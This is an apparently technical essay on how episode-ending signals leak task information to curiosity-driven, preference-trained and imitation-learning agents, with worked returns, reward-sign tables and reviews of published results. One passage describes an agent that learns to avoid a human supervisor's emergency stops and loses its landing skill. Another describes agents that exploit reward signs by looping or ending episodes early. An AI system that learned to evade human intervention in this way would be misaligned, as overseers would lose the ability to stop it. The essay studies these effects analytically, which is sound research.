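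When the episode ends at a success, the same incentive works against the task. In Basic, killing the monster stops all further reward, so an agent with a constant positive reward should leave it alive until time runs out. This problem is known in imitation learning, where *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes how a strictly positive reward can keep an agent moving in loops instead of finishing. A negative reward encourages the agent to end the episode sooner. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) restricts learned rewards to negative values in a landing task, where an ending generally indicates success.

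Neutral endings, which come whether the agent succeeds or fails, give no guidance about how to succeed. If every episode lasts 2,100 steps, every policy earns the same return from a constant reward per step, whether that reward is positive or negative. In Predict Position, the agent can affect when the episode ends, but a hit and a miss both end it. With a positive reward the agent does best by holding fire, and with a negative one by firing at once in any direction, so it doesn't learn to aim in either case.

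Pong is a less clear case. A match ends when either player has enough points, so winning cuts off future reward just as losing does. A survival incentive would favour long rallies, which teach the agent to return the ball but not to win the point. Burda and colleagues saw this pattern in curious agents with no end-of-episode signal. Episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, which they interpret as the agents maximising bounces instead of points. In its runs with simulated feedback, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced episode endings with a penalty in every Atari game it used except Pong, which fits the view that the end of a match is not a failure in itself.

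In some environments, both success and failure end the episode. Dsouza (2022), in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning*, describes a grid where this happens at the goal and in the lava. A negative reward makes ending the episode in the lava as good as reaching the goal, and a positive reward gives the agent equal reason to avoid both, so neither sign solves the task.

### The vest in the VizDoom maze

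Pathak and colleagues tested their curious agent in the My Way Home maze. In their version, the vest is worth +1 and there is no time penalty. The reasoning below is about an agent that has only the curiosity reward but does receive the end-of-episode signal. It is based on the formulas, and no one has reported it as a result for this maze.

Suppose the agent earns an average reward of 0.05 per step while it wanders through the rooms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, continuing to wander is worth about 5. Early in an episode, the time limit hardly changes this value, since rewards more than a few hundred steps away add very little to it. Touching the vest ends the episode, so the agent gets one last prediction error and nothing after it. The vest may be surprising enough to make this worthwhile the first few times, but the forward model soon learns to predict it. After that, touching the vest lowers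 the agent's return, so the agent should learn to avoid it, even though the task is to find it.

An agent that avoids the vest has more time to explore everywhere else, so it could cover the maze very well and never complete the task. A map of the rooms it visited might not show this failure. Pathak and colleagues judged their reward-free runs by the rooms the agent visited and did not report how often it reached the vest, so those runs can't confirm or refute the argument.

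Suppose the agent also receives the task's reward. If reaching the vest gives a reward of 1 and wandering gives $c$ per step, wandering is worth about $100c$, so the agent should go straight to the vest only if $c$ is below roughly 0.01. In practice, agents with both rewards usually reach the vest. The curious agent of Pathak and colleagues had a success rate of 100% from a starting room 270 steps away, and it achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs from 350 steps away. The curiosity reward in those runs was evidently too small, or faded too quickly, to keep the agent from the vest. The small time penalty in the standard version of the task would not help much, because a curiosity reward of 0.0001 per tic would cancel it.

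### What the signal reveals and what it leaves out

The end-of-episode signal reveals which states the designers made terminal. In Breakout, the agent can learn from it that losing the last ball differs from every other event on the screen. The signal doesn't indicate whether an ending is good or bad, so whether the agent seeks or avoids endings depends on the sign of its reward. If its curiosity reward is never negative, an ending can only cut off future reward, so the agent has reason to avoid every ending. This helps it in Breakout but hurts it when the goal is to reach the vest, because reaching the vest ends the episode.

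The signal also doesn't reveal how to earn points. With a reward of +1 per step, a Breakout agent that never presses "fire" to serve the ball has a return of 100, the same as a player who never misses, but it scores zero. Burda and colleagues' example therefore works only if the ball gets served, for example because software presses the button automatically or because the agent keeps trying random actions.

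In Breakout, a curious agent has a reason to serve the ball because an idle screen soon becomes predictable and yields almost no reward, while a ball in play keeps changing the wall. If the agent also receives the end-of-episode signal, the incentive to survive gives it an additional reason to avoid losing the ball. Together, these incentives cover most of what a beginner has to learn, even though the reward doesn't include the game's score.

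## Has this leak been shown to distort results?

Researchers have shown the distortion most clearly in imitation learning, where some agents scored well even though their only information about the task was when episodes ended. Like researchers who study curiosity, people who train agents from human feedback or expert recordings withhold the task's reward to see how well an agent can learn from something else, so an end-of-episode signal that reveals the task can inflate their results.

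### Learning from human preferences

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's judgements instead of a score. A person watches two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward predictor learns to give each step a number so that the preferred clip tends to have the higher total. The agent then trains on those numbers.

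Christiano and colleagues found that endings such as a death or a fall give the agent information about the task even when it can't observe the reward. They called this a "subtle source of supervision" and changed their tasks so that episode length no longer depended on the agent's behaviour. Some of their simulated robot tasks normally stop when the robot falls over, so they let these continue and added a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn about. In seven Atari games, they still reset the game after it ended but hid lost lives and game over from the agent. Burda and colleagues later also withheld the end-of-episode signal from curious agents.

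With the endings hidden, an agent in Breakout has no automatic reason to keep the ball in play. A human judge can give it one by preferring clips in which the agent doesn't miss. In some runs, however, a program replaced the judge and picked whichever clip earned more reward in the game. Losing the last ball doesn't lower the score, so this program would not have marked a clip down for it. For these runs, Christiano and colleagues put a penalty at the end of each episode in every game except Pong, and the agent had to infer the penalty from the comparisons.

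The mathematics of preference learning gives another reason to avoid episodes of variable length. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, the model's probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r_1}}{e^{\sum \hat r_1} + e^{\sum \hat r_2}}$$

When the clips have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises both totals equally, so the probability doesn't change. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether the rewards should be mostly positive or mostly negative. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. If episodes could vary in length, that arbitrary choice would affect whether the agent prolonged them or cut them short.

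They did not report matching runs with the signals left in, so their work supports the concern but doesn't measure how much the signals distort results. It also shows that long episodes can have other causes. When they trained the reward predictor only on comparisons from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies, even though the agent received no end-of-episode signal.

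### How an imitation reward gets its sign

In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert. A second network, the *discriminator*, takes a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with $D$, while the discriminator keeps training to tell the two apart. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Researchers must choose a formula to convert $D$ into a reward, and the common formulas give rewards with different signs.

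| Reward formula | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Negative: $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Neutral: $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three formulas give a higher reward to an action that looks more like the expert's. But if the learning algorithm assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends, the positive formula gives the agent an incentive to survive, and the negative one makes it try to end the episode.

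### A third of expert performance without an expert

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how much an agent could learn from this alone. They used Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward and the episode ends if it falls into a bad pose. They computed rewards using the positive formula and an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent received a reward of 0.69 at every step and no information from the expert.

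The agent trained on a constant reward scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a network directly to copy the expert's actions. Hopper's score includes a bonus for every step the robot survives, so some of that 1,000 may come from staying upright without hopping. Even so, anyone who saw only the score could have thought the agent was imitating the expert, which it had never observed. Burda and colleagues did not report this constant-reward control for curious agents.

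The same positive reward can prevent an agent from finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another agent goes back to the first state once before it finishes:

$$\text{expert: } s_1 \to s_2 \to \text{goal} \qquad \text{detour: } s_1 \to s_2 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to \text{goal}$$

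A fully trained discriminator gives the backward move a reward of about 0 because the expert never makes it. The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of both the expert's and the other agent's steps, so $D = 1/2$ and the reward is 0.69. The final move is half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the other agent's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour has a return of about 2.44 and the direct route about 1.78, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as unlike the expert's.

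Kostrikov and colleagues found the same problem with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block or push one block next to another as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and a value of zero after endings, the agent failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations to learn from.

Their correction replaces the assumed zero with a value that the agent learns. When an episode ends, the agent enters an artificial *absorbing state*, which it can never leave. An extra input marks this state, and the discriminator compares how often the expert and the agent reach it. If the learned reward in the absorbing state is $\rho$ per step, the return from the last real step $T$ becomes

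$$G_T = r_T + \gamma\rho + \gamma^2\rho + \gamma^3\rho + \cdots$$

If the expert usually finishes the task and the agent does not, reaching the absorbing state looks like expert behavior, so its reward rises and encourages the agent to finish. If a Hopper agent falls too often, it enters the absorbing state more often than the expert does, so that state's reward drops. With this correction and a more efficient learning algorithm, the robot arm learned its tasks quickly.

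With $\gamma = 0.99$, the terms after $r_T$ add up to 99 times the learned reward, so an error of 0.1 in that reward changes the value of ending an episode by about 10. Kostrikov and colleagues tried calculating the sum directly with the formula for an infinite series, but found this much less stable than having the learning algorithm estimate it gradually.

### Positive, negative and neutral rewards in five grid worlds

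*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared the three formulas in five small grid worlds. Episodes in all five end when the agent completes the task, but in three they can also end in failure.

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal.
- In DoorKey, it must pick up a key and unlock a door on the way to the goal.
- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success.
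- In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door and then the blue one. Opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red one is still shut.
- In DistShift, the agent must cross a room to reach a goal, and touching lava also ends the episode.

The agents learned from 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. As a control, Jena and colleagues trained agents with the discriminator fixed at 0.5, so the reward was constant. The table shows the share of test episodes in which each agent completed the task.

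| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, trained | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, trained | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, trained | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

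Agents trained with the positive formula ran to the time limit in every environment and almost never completed a task, even though they had the same expert recordings as the others. Agents trained with a constant negative reward solved Empty every time without any information from the expert. Reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode early there, so it is also the only early way to stop the penalty.

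The difference in success rate between the trained and constant negative rewards gives a rough measure of how much the expert's recordings helped. They made no difference in Empty, so even a perfect score there is no evidence of imitation. They raised the success rate by 20 percentage points in DistShift and by 83 in RedBlueDoors, where a high score is fairly strong evidence that the agent imitated the expert.

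In GoToDoor, the constant negative reward led agents to open the nearest door, which should be red about a quarter of the time. Jena and colleagues give a success rate of 25% in their text but 38% in their table. With the trained discriminator, the negative reward produced shorter episodes than the neutral one but slightly fewer successes, which suggests some agents still opened the wrong door to finish sooner.

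The evidence that neutral rewards beat negative ones is weaker than the evidence against positive ones. Each figure comes from 60 test episodes, 20 for each of three training runs, so the difference in GoToDoor is about two episodes. Jena and colleagues also argue that a neutral reward removes both biases, because a looping agent receives a penalty for each step that doesn't look like the expert's. Their proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives $+R$ for expert actions and $-R$ for all others.

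Kostrikov and colleagues had already found a problem with the same neutral formula in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a close relative of GAIL. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's unskilled behaviour, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end episodes early. The five grid worlds are not a strong test of this objection because every task ends on success. A task like Hopper, where the agent has to keep going, would test it better.

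The absorbing state did badly in GoToDoor for a different reason. It gives every ending the same future value, so the agent can gain much of the benefit by opening any door. Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so these results may understate how well the original works.

### One algorithm with opposite biases

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests simple enough to isolate the effect of episode endings. An agent moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, but from the second state it can also move to a third, which ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, every state has a reward of +1, so the agent should keep moving until time runs out. In EarlyTerm−, every state has a reward of −1, so the agent should end the episode as soon as possible. The agent never sees these rewards and has to learn from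 recordings of the best policy.

An algorithm that learns properly from the recordings should pass both tests. Freire and colleagues ran three publicly available implementations of GAIL with 15 random seeds each. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random play in EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one of them on a task like Hopper could mistake its bias for an ability to imitate.

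They also tested the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues, which performed like an expert in some runs and like random play in others. In these tests, every clip of a given length has the same total reward, so comparing clips gives the reward predictor no information. The predictor kept its random initial rewards, which determined whether the agent stayed or left. These rewards acted as the arbitrary constant in the preference formula, and the implementation didn't account for early endings.

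### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) isolates the signal in a setting closer to practical robotics, where a human supervisor can stop the agent in an emergency. The agent's policy first learned to land a simulated spacecraft from demonstrations, and was then trained further with a penalty of −1 for each emergency stop.

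In one control experiment, Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so further training should have left the policy unchanged. But they also treated each emergency stop as a termination in the learning algorithm. The agent learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at landing collapsed. They explain that a termination cuts off all the other rewards the agent could have collected, and that this loss outweighs everything else. They fixed the problem by treating emergency stops as truncations, which keeps the value of the next state in the learning target.

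The same study shows why avoiding a bad ending may not be enough to learn a task. When the supervisor stops the spacecraft only for descending too fast near the ground, an agent trained solely to avoid stops can avoid them by never approaching the ground. Pronovost and colleagues kept their agent close to its original policy so that it would still try to land.

The choice of reward formula is also an open question. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a large language model to search for better ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward.

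Some researchers still describe experiments as reward-free when agents can receive the end-of-episode signal. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, withholds the task's reward but includes termination flags in what the environment returns. One test was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the episode ends if the pole falls, and the score is the number of steps survived. The average scores over 30 seeds were:

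| Reward for the agent | CartPole score |
|---|---|
| Li's learned internal reward | 243.2 |
| Prediction error | 80.8 |
| RND | 62.0 |
| Zero at every step | 9.3 |

Zero reward is a poorer control for a survival incentive than a constant positive reward, because it gives long and short episodes the same return. If the learning algorithm used the episode-end flags in the usual way, a survival incentive could explain part of why prediction error and RND outperformed zero reward. Both curiosity rewards did worse than zero reward in a second test, Taxi, where delivering a passenger ends the episode. A survival incentive would discourage delivery, which fits this result, but Taxi also penalises illegal pick-ups and drop-offs, so the low scores could have another cause.

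Researchers can legitimately use termination as a signal when they intend it to be part of the task. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) trains agents to reach goals without failing and uses termination as an explicit one-bit signal of failure. It reports that correcting for the future lost to failures improved both survival and success at reaching goals.

### What the software libraries recommend

The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of imitation and reward-learning algorithms, strongly recommends testing these algorithms only on fixed-length episodes. It notes that an agent can solve CartPole or the car-driving task MountainCar by learning only the sign of the reward. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL or preference learning on variable-length episodes. Behavioural cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and can't exploit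 the endings.

Users can override the error, and the documentation describes when this might be reasonable. One example is a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. Knowing that falling is bad makes the task only slightly easier, but according to the documentation, researchers should still disclose that the agent had this information.

A companion project, seals (*Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*), provides versions of standard test environments without side channels such as variable episode lengths or a visible score. Its Atari games have episodes of constant length, but most still display the score, according to the project. The teams behind DERAIL, imitation and seals overlap, so the projects' agreement is not independent confirmation.

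The Gymnasium software addresses a narrower problem by separating termination from truncation. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that many programmers had treated the old "done" flag as a termination even when time had run out. In July 2022, Gymnasium's developers checked the top four Google results for a tutorial on a popular learning algorithm and found that only one handled the difference correctly. True terminations still get a value of zero, so the change doesn't prevent a task leak.

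### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy removes a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length episodes | The agent's control over episode length | A visible reset, if the game restarts during the episode | Time spent on play after the outcome is clear |
| Withheld signal | The automatic value of zero after an ending | A visible reset | Poor learning with some algorithms |
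| Learned penalty | The need for an end-of-episode signal | Information about failure, now in the reward | Someone must decide which endings are failures |
| Absorbing state | The assumption that endings are worth zero | Information about which states end the episode | A modified environment and another reward to learn |
| Neutral reward | A reward that always has the same sign | The signal and the value of zero | Possible bias early in training |

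Fixed-length episodes are the most thorough remedy in principle, but they can slow training, because after a failure the agent keeps collecting experience that can't affect the result, such as the time a fallen robot spends on the floor. Some environments also have no natural way to continue after an ending. For these, seals' *Utilities* offers two options. One hides the ending and resets the environment automatically, and the other shows the agent a fixed observation from then on.

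How much hiding the signal hurts learning depends on the algorithm. When Luo hid the signal in the game Catch but kept the resets, an advantage actor-critic agent failed. In another version, where the ball keeps bouncing and the game never ends, the same algorithm scored 0.006 on a normalised scale, while two others scored 0.769 and 0.939. But Christiano and colleagues used advantage actor-critic successfully in several Atari games with the endings hidden, so the problem must also depend on the task or the settings.

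Absorbing states change how an algorithm values episode ends, but they do not stop the task leak. According to the imitation documentation, they only let different algorithms exploit it equally well. Learned penalties put information about failure into the reward. That is acceptable if human feedback is supposed to provide this information, but it would defeat the purpose of a curiosity experiment.

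An absorbing state would not help a purely curious agent either. If the screen never changes after death, the agent soon learns to predict it and the curiosity reward falls to almost zero, so death would again cut off nearly all future reward. Withholding the signal and letting the game restart avoids this, because the agent can keep earning curiosity reward in the next game.

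## Why avoid death if nothing marks it as an ending?

Burda and colleagues found that their curious agents avoided dying even without an end-of-episode signal. They write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring", and they attribute the avoidance to the reset, which returns the agent to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start so often that it can predict nearly everything there, so it earns little curiosity reward.

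Breakout is the main example. Each time the ball knocks out bricks, the remaining wall becomes more irregular, and its pattern is rarer in the forward model's training data. Losing the last ball restores the full wall, which the agent has seen at the start of every game. To keep encountering unfamiliar patterns, the agent has to keep the ball in play, and it scores points as a by-product.

This explanation depends on curiosity rewards fading with repetition, unlike points in a game. Burda and colleagues warn in their RND paper that an agent with a non-episodic return for the score could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly. A curious agent that tried this would soon learn to predict the opening and stop getting a curiosity reward for it.

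### What a death costs

Suppose an agent has reached a part of the game that it can't yet predict, the frontier, where it earns 1 unit of curiosity reward per step. If it dies, it earns 0.1 per step for the 50 steps it needs to get back, and then 1 per step again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two returns are

$$\text{carry on: } \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100$$

$$\text{die: } 0.1 \times \frac{1-0.99^{50}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{50} \times 100 \approx 3.9 + 60.5 \approx 64.5$$

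Dying therefore costs about 35.5. With the end-of-episode signal, the return after death would be 0 and dying would cost the full 100.

More generally, let $r_F$ be the reward per step at the frontier, $r_O$ the reward per step in the opening, and $k$ the number of steps needed to get back. Then

$$\text{cost of death} = (r_F - r_O)\,\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent earns the same reward from step $k$ onwards whether or not it dies, so dying changes its reward only during the replay. The term $r_F - r_O$ is the reward it loses on each step of the replay. The fraction is the number of those steps with later ones discounted, which is about 39.5 for a 50-step replay. It is close to $k$ for short replays and levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here, as replays get longer.

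The table gives the cost for other distances and opening rewards, with the frontier reward fixed at 1.

| Steps to replay | Opening pays 0.1 | Opening pays 0.5 | Opening pays 1 | With the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 35.5 | 19.7 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 77.9 | 43.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 89.4 | 49.7 | 0 | 100 |

Resetting the agent to the start can deter it from dying almost as strongly as an end-of-episode signal does, but only if the opening offers very little curiosity reward and the agent takes a long time to get back to where it died. A reset can never be the stronger deterrent, because curiosity rewards are never negative, so even the worst possible replay earns zero reward, the same as after an episode ends.

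### Taking risks to see something new

How an agent accounts for a game over affects which risks it will take. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. She will probably fail and get a game over, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. If Alice were an agent with episodic returns, a game over would reduce her future return to zero, which might make her too cautious. They argue that what she really loses is the time she spends replaying the beginning, which now interests her less.

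In the worked example, suppose that staying where she is has a value of 100, the secret room would yield 2 per step, for a value of 200, and a failed jump is fatal. With the end-of-episode signal, the jump is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of success. Without the signal, failure still has a value of 64.5, so the threshold drops to about 26%. An agent without the signal should therefore attempt many jumps that an agent with the signal would refuse, even though both have some reason to stay alive.

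### Rewards that fade or run out

The formula holds the rewards fixed, but real curiosity rewards fade as the forward model learns. They fade little over a single death, because the forward model has little time to change. Burda and colleagues usually collected 128 steps from each copy of the game between updates, and with a discount factor of 0.99, most of the return comes from the next hundred or so steps.

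The limited supply of new territory matters more. Suppose the agent has only 100 steps of new material left, after which every step gives a reward of 0.1. Carrying on is then worth about 67.1. Dying is worth about 44.5, because the agent replays 50 dull steps and then reaches the same new material. The loss from dying falls from 35.5 to 22.5 because death only delays what the agent was about to see.

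But the new material may no longer be new when the agent gets back to it. All the parallel copies of the game train the same forward model, so while one copy replays the opening, others may reach the frontier and make it familiar. In the extreme case, everything new becomes familiar during those 50 steps, and dying leaves the agent with a return of only 10, a loss of about 57. A real agent's loss probably lies between these extremes and depends on how many copies are near the frontier at the time.

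### When should a curious agent start and stop avoiding death?

At the beginning of training, the opening of the game is as new to the agent as everything else, so being sent back there doesn't reduce its curiosity reward. A reset reduces the reward once the agent can predict the opening but not what comes after it. If the agent eventually learns to predict the whole game, this difference disappears. Its aversion to death should therefore rise and then fall during training.

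With the signal, the pattern is different, as the cost of death in three cases shows.

| Reward per step | Signal kept | Signal withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere, because everything is new | 100 | 0 |
| 1 at the frontier, 0.1 in a 50-step opening | 100 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 everywhere, because everything is familiar | 10 | 0 |

An agent that receives the end-of-episode signal has a reason to survive from the start, and a weaker one once little in the game is new to it. Rescaling the rewards may strengthen that weaker incentive. Without the signal, however, rescaling can't give the agent a reason to survive if the start of the game and the furthest point it has reached give the same reward.

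The aversion should also vary between games, from strong when death sends the player back through a long familiar stretch to weak when the player restarts close to where they died. For the same reason, a larger gap in novelty should make an agent more careful even if the distance is the same.

In Breakout, the loss from missing a ball should vary between balls. Missing one of the first four causes no reset, so most of the loss comes from bringing the reset closer. If the last ball typically lasts 200 steps, a loss of 35.5 at the reset is discounted to about 4.8 when the agent misses the fourth ball. The agent should therefore defend its last ball much more carefully than the others, provided it can tell which ball is the last. Burda and colleagues do not report misses ball by ball, but anyone with recordings of the agents' games could count them.

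### How the code rewards the step across a reset

The formula leaves out the fatal step, when the screen jumps from a half-demolished wall to a full one. The researchers' code determines whether the agent earns curiosity reward for that jump.

OpenAI's released code for the large-scale study computes the curiosity reward in *dynamics.py*. The function takes observations and actions and returns the forward model's prediction error for each step. It doesn't take the end-of-episode signal as an input, and it doesn't skip steps on which a game ended. If the next observation is the opening screen, the agent therefore earns a reward for any error in predicting that screen.

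OpenAI's file doesn't determine which observation follows a death, because another part of the program supplies the data. The code for *Dynamic Bottleneck*, a later exploration method presented at NeurIPS 2021, shows how a complete program of this kind can work. It computes a different intrinsic reward, but it divides up the data and feeds in observations and actions almost exactly as OpenAI's file does. The details below come from this later program, and the original could differ.

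When a game ends, the program immediately resets it and shows the agent the opening screen instead of the final one, so the opening screen appears to be the direct result of the agent's last action. The program then computes the intrinsic reward for that step as for any other. It records the end-of-episode flag for statistics on scores and episode lengths, but by default it sets the flag to zero when it calculates returns. The value of the opening screen therefore counts in full towards the value of the fatal action, as it does in the worked example.

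Three other settings affect what a reset means to the agent.

- Only the end of the whole game triggers a reset. Losing a single life does not.
- A game also resets after 4,500 steps, which is about five minutes of play at normal speed. The value carries across this reset too, so the agent treats running out of time just as it treats dying.
- The standard setup lets each new game run for a random number of frames, up to 30, before the agent takes over. In Breakout this makes little difference because nothing happens before the serve, but in a game with moving enemies the opening screen would vary slightly.

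Dying loses the agent less reward than the formula gives, because the fatal step itself earns a reward. If the jump to the opening produces a prediction error of 10 instead of the usual 1, the loss in the worked example falls from 35.5 to about 26. The error would have to exceed 36 before dying became the better choice. The forward model should learn to predict the jump after enough deaths, but a jump that stays surprising, like an opening that stays interesting, would give the agent less reason to avoid death, or even a reason to seek it.

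### Does the reset still leak the task?

Breakout's designers decided that losing five balls means losing the game, so the player returns to a full wall after the fifth lost ball. A curious agent experiences this reset even though it receives no signal marking the loss.

The screen also shows information about the task. Breakout displays the score and the number of balls left, and Burda and colleagues do not mention covering these numbers. An agent that can read the ball count knows how close it is to a reset. *Dynamic Bottleneck* keeps the whole screen for Atari games but crops the top of the picture in Mario, where the score and time appear. If the original Mario agents saw the same cropped picture, they had to learn to survive without those displays.

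The reset arguably still leaks information about the task. If the designers had made the game restart after the tenth broken brick instead of the fifth lost ball, the same mechanism would give a curious agent a reason not to break the tenth brick. The designers' choice would determine what the agent avoids, even though its reward would be computed the same way. Such resets are also artificial. A robot that drops a plate doesn't return to the start of the day with the plate intact, so an agent that learned to be careful because of resets might not be careful without them.

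The opposing view is that a reset is an ordinary fact about the environment. Any explorer has to learn where its actions lead, and a trapdoor back to the entrance of a maze does not reveal the solution. Burda and colleagues take this view when they treat death as just another transition. A human player also returns to the start after a game over and has to decide how much that matters.

A constant reward of +1 per step helps to separate the two views, because it gives an agent a reason to survive if a signal marks death as the end of the episode, but not if death only returns the agent to the opening. The reset deters dying only if the agent finds the opening less rewarding than what it was doing, and it would prefer to die if the opening were interesting enough.

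This makes the reset a much weaker source of guidance than the signal, and "leak" seems the wrong word for it. If every piece of information about the task outside the reward counted as a leak, so would the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and an agent that couldn't see those would have nothing to explore. But the concern about a leak still has some merit, because a curious agent's survival in Breakout depends partly on a rule that the designers wrote to punish failure. Its survival therefore can't show that curiosity would make an agent avoid failure in an environment without such a rule.

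### How strong is the evidence?

The large-scale study supports this mechanism with an observation and some graphs. Burda and colleagues state that their agents avoided dying because of the familiar opening, but they do not report how many deaths occurred or compare prediction errors before and after a reset. The explanation is at least consistent with their use of non-episodic returns.

The graphs show average episode lengths during training for eight Atari games and Mario. The mechanism predicts longer episodes, but they can have other causes. A moving ball is more interesting than an idle screen, so a Breakout agent might keep hitting the ball for the immediate reward and survive as a side effect. It would do this even if losing the last ball had no effect on the wall. An agent that never served the ball would also have very long episodes, even though it wasn't avoiding death.

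Pong shows that this is a serious possibility. Every point begins with a new serve on the same empty court, so the start of a new match looks much like the start of any other point. The agent has little to replay and the restart is hardly less novel than the play before it, so by the formula the agent loses almost nothing when a match ends. Yet the Pong agents' episodes grew longer. When curious agents controlled both paddles, rallies became so long that the Atari emulator broke down, cycling through background colours and no longer responding to the agents' actions. If an interesting rally can by itself produce episodes that long, then long episodes in Breakout are weak evidence that the agent is avoiding a dull opening.

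The study has no set of runs that differ only in where the game restarts. Emulators can save and restore a game's state, and some of the earlier research on Montezuma's Revenge that Burda and colleagues cite relied on access to that state. An experimenter could withhold the signal in every run and vary only the restart point. The formula gives these predictions with the numbers from the worked example.

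| After game over, play restarts at | What the agent earns before returning to 1 per step | Cost of death |
|---|---|---|
| The usual opening | 0.1 per step for 50 steps | 35.5 |
| A point halfway back to the frontier | 0.1 per step for 25 steps | 20.0 |
| The frontier, with all lives restored | No delay | 0 |
| An unseen level | 2 per step for 50 steps | −39.5 |

The negative value in the last row means that the agent should prefer to die, at least until the new level becomes familiar. Restarting at the frontier would also train the forward model more on that part of the game, which would shrink the novelty gap for a different reason. The experimenter would therefore need to record the curiosity reward before and after each death, as well as how often the agent died. If the agents died equally rarely wherever the game restarted, despite clear differences in those rewards, a familiar opening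 could not explain why they avoid death.

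## When does the reset fail to deter dying?

A reset deters a curious agent from dying only if the start of the game is less surprising than whatever the agent was doing when it died. In some games, dying is itself surprising, or play restarts somewhere the agent has never seen. The prediction model may also get worse at predicting the start of the game, which makes returning there surprising again. If death is final, the agent doesn't return to the start at all.

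### Danger as a source of novelty

In their RND paper, Burda and colleagues plot the curiosity reward over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. They match the spikes in reward to events in the game. Four spikes coincide with losing a life and eight with narrowly escaping an enemy. Others coincide with a difficult obstacle or a new object, and a large spike comes at the end, when the agent handles the torch.

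The agent lost several lives within this one episode, so most of those spikes can't come from the jump to the opening after a game over. Losing a life was itself surprising. It also forfeits little reward if the game puts the player back only a short way. In the earlier worked example, the agent earns a reward of 1 per step at the frontier and 0.1 on familiar ground. A setback of 10 steps would be worth accepting if the fatal step gave a reward of more than about 9.5, compared with about 36 for a game over followed by a 50-step replay.

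A single episode can't show whether the spikes were large enough to make the agent seek death. They may not have been, because the agent dies in game after game and the predictor trains on those deaths too. Losing a life to the first enemy in the game should soon look familiar, though losing one in a newly discovered room may still look new.

Narrow escapes attract the agent for longer, because it can repeat them without losing progress. Burda and colleagues noticed that their agents often did this, and called the behaviour "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, going in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall.

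They suggest this might happen because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience. An unskilled agent that comes near a skull soon dies or moves away, so it adds few frames to the training data, while an agent standing in a safe corner can add hundreds. The predictor is therefore less accurate near the skull than in the corner.

Burda and colleagues did not test this explanation. An agent that dances with a skull for long enough should find the skull familiar too, although sticky actions may delay this by varying the timing of each jump. These agents were also rewarded for their score, and that reward's return stopped at game over, so they had a second reason to stay alive while they danced.

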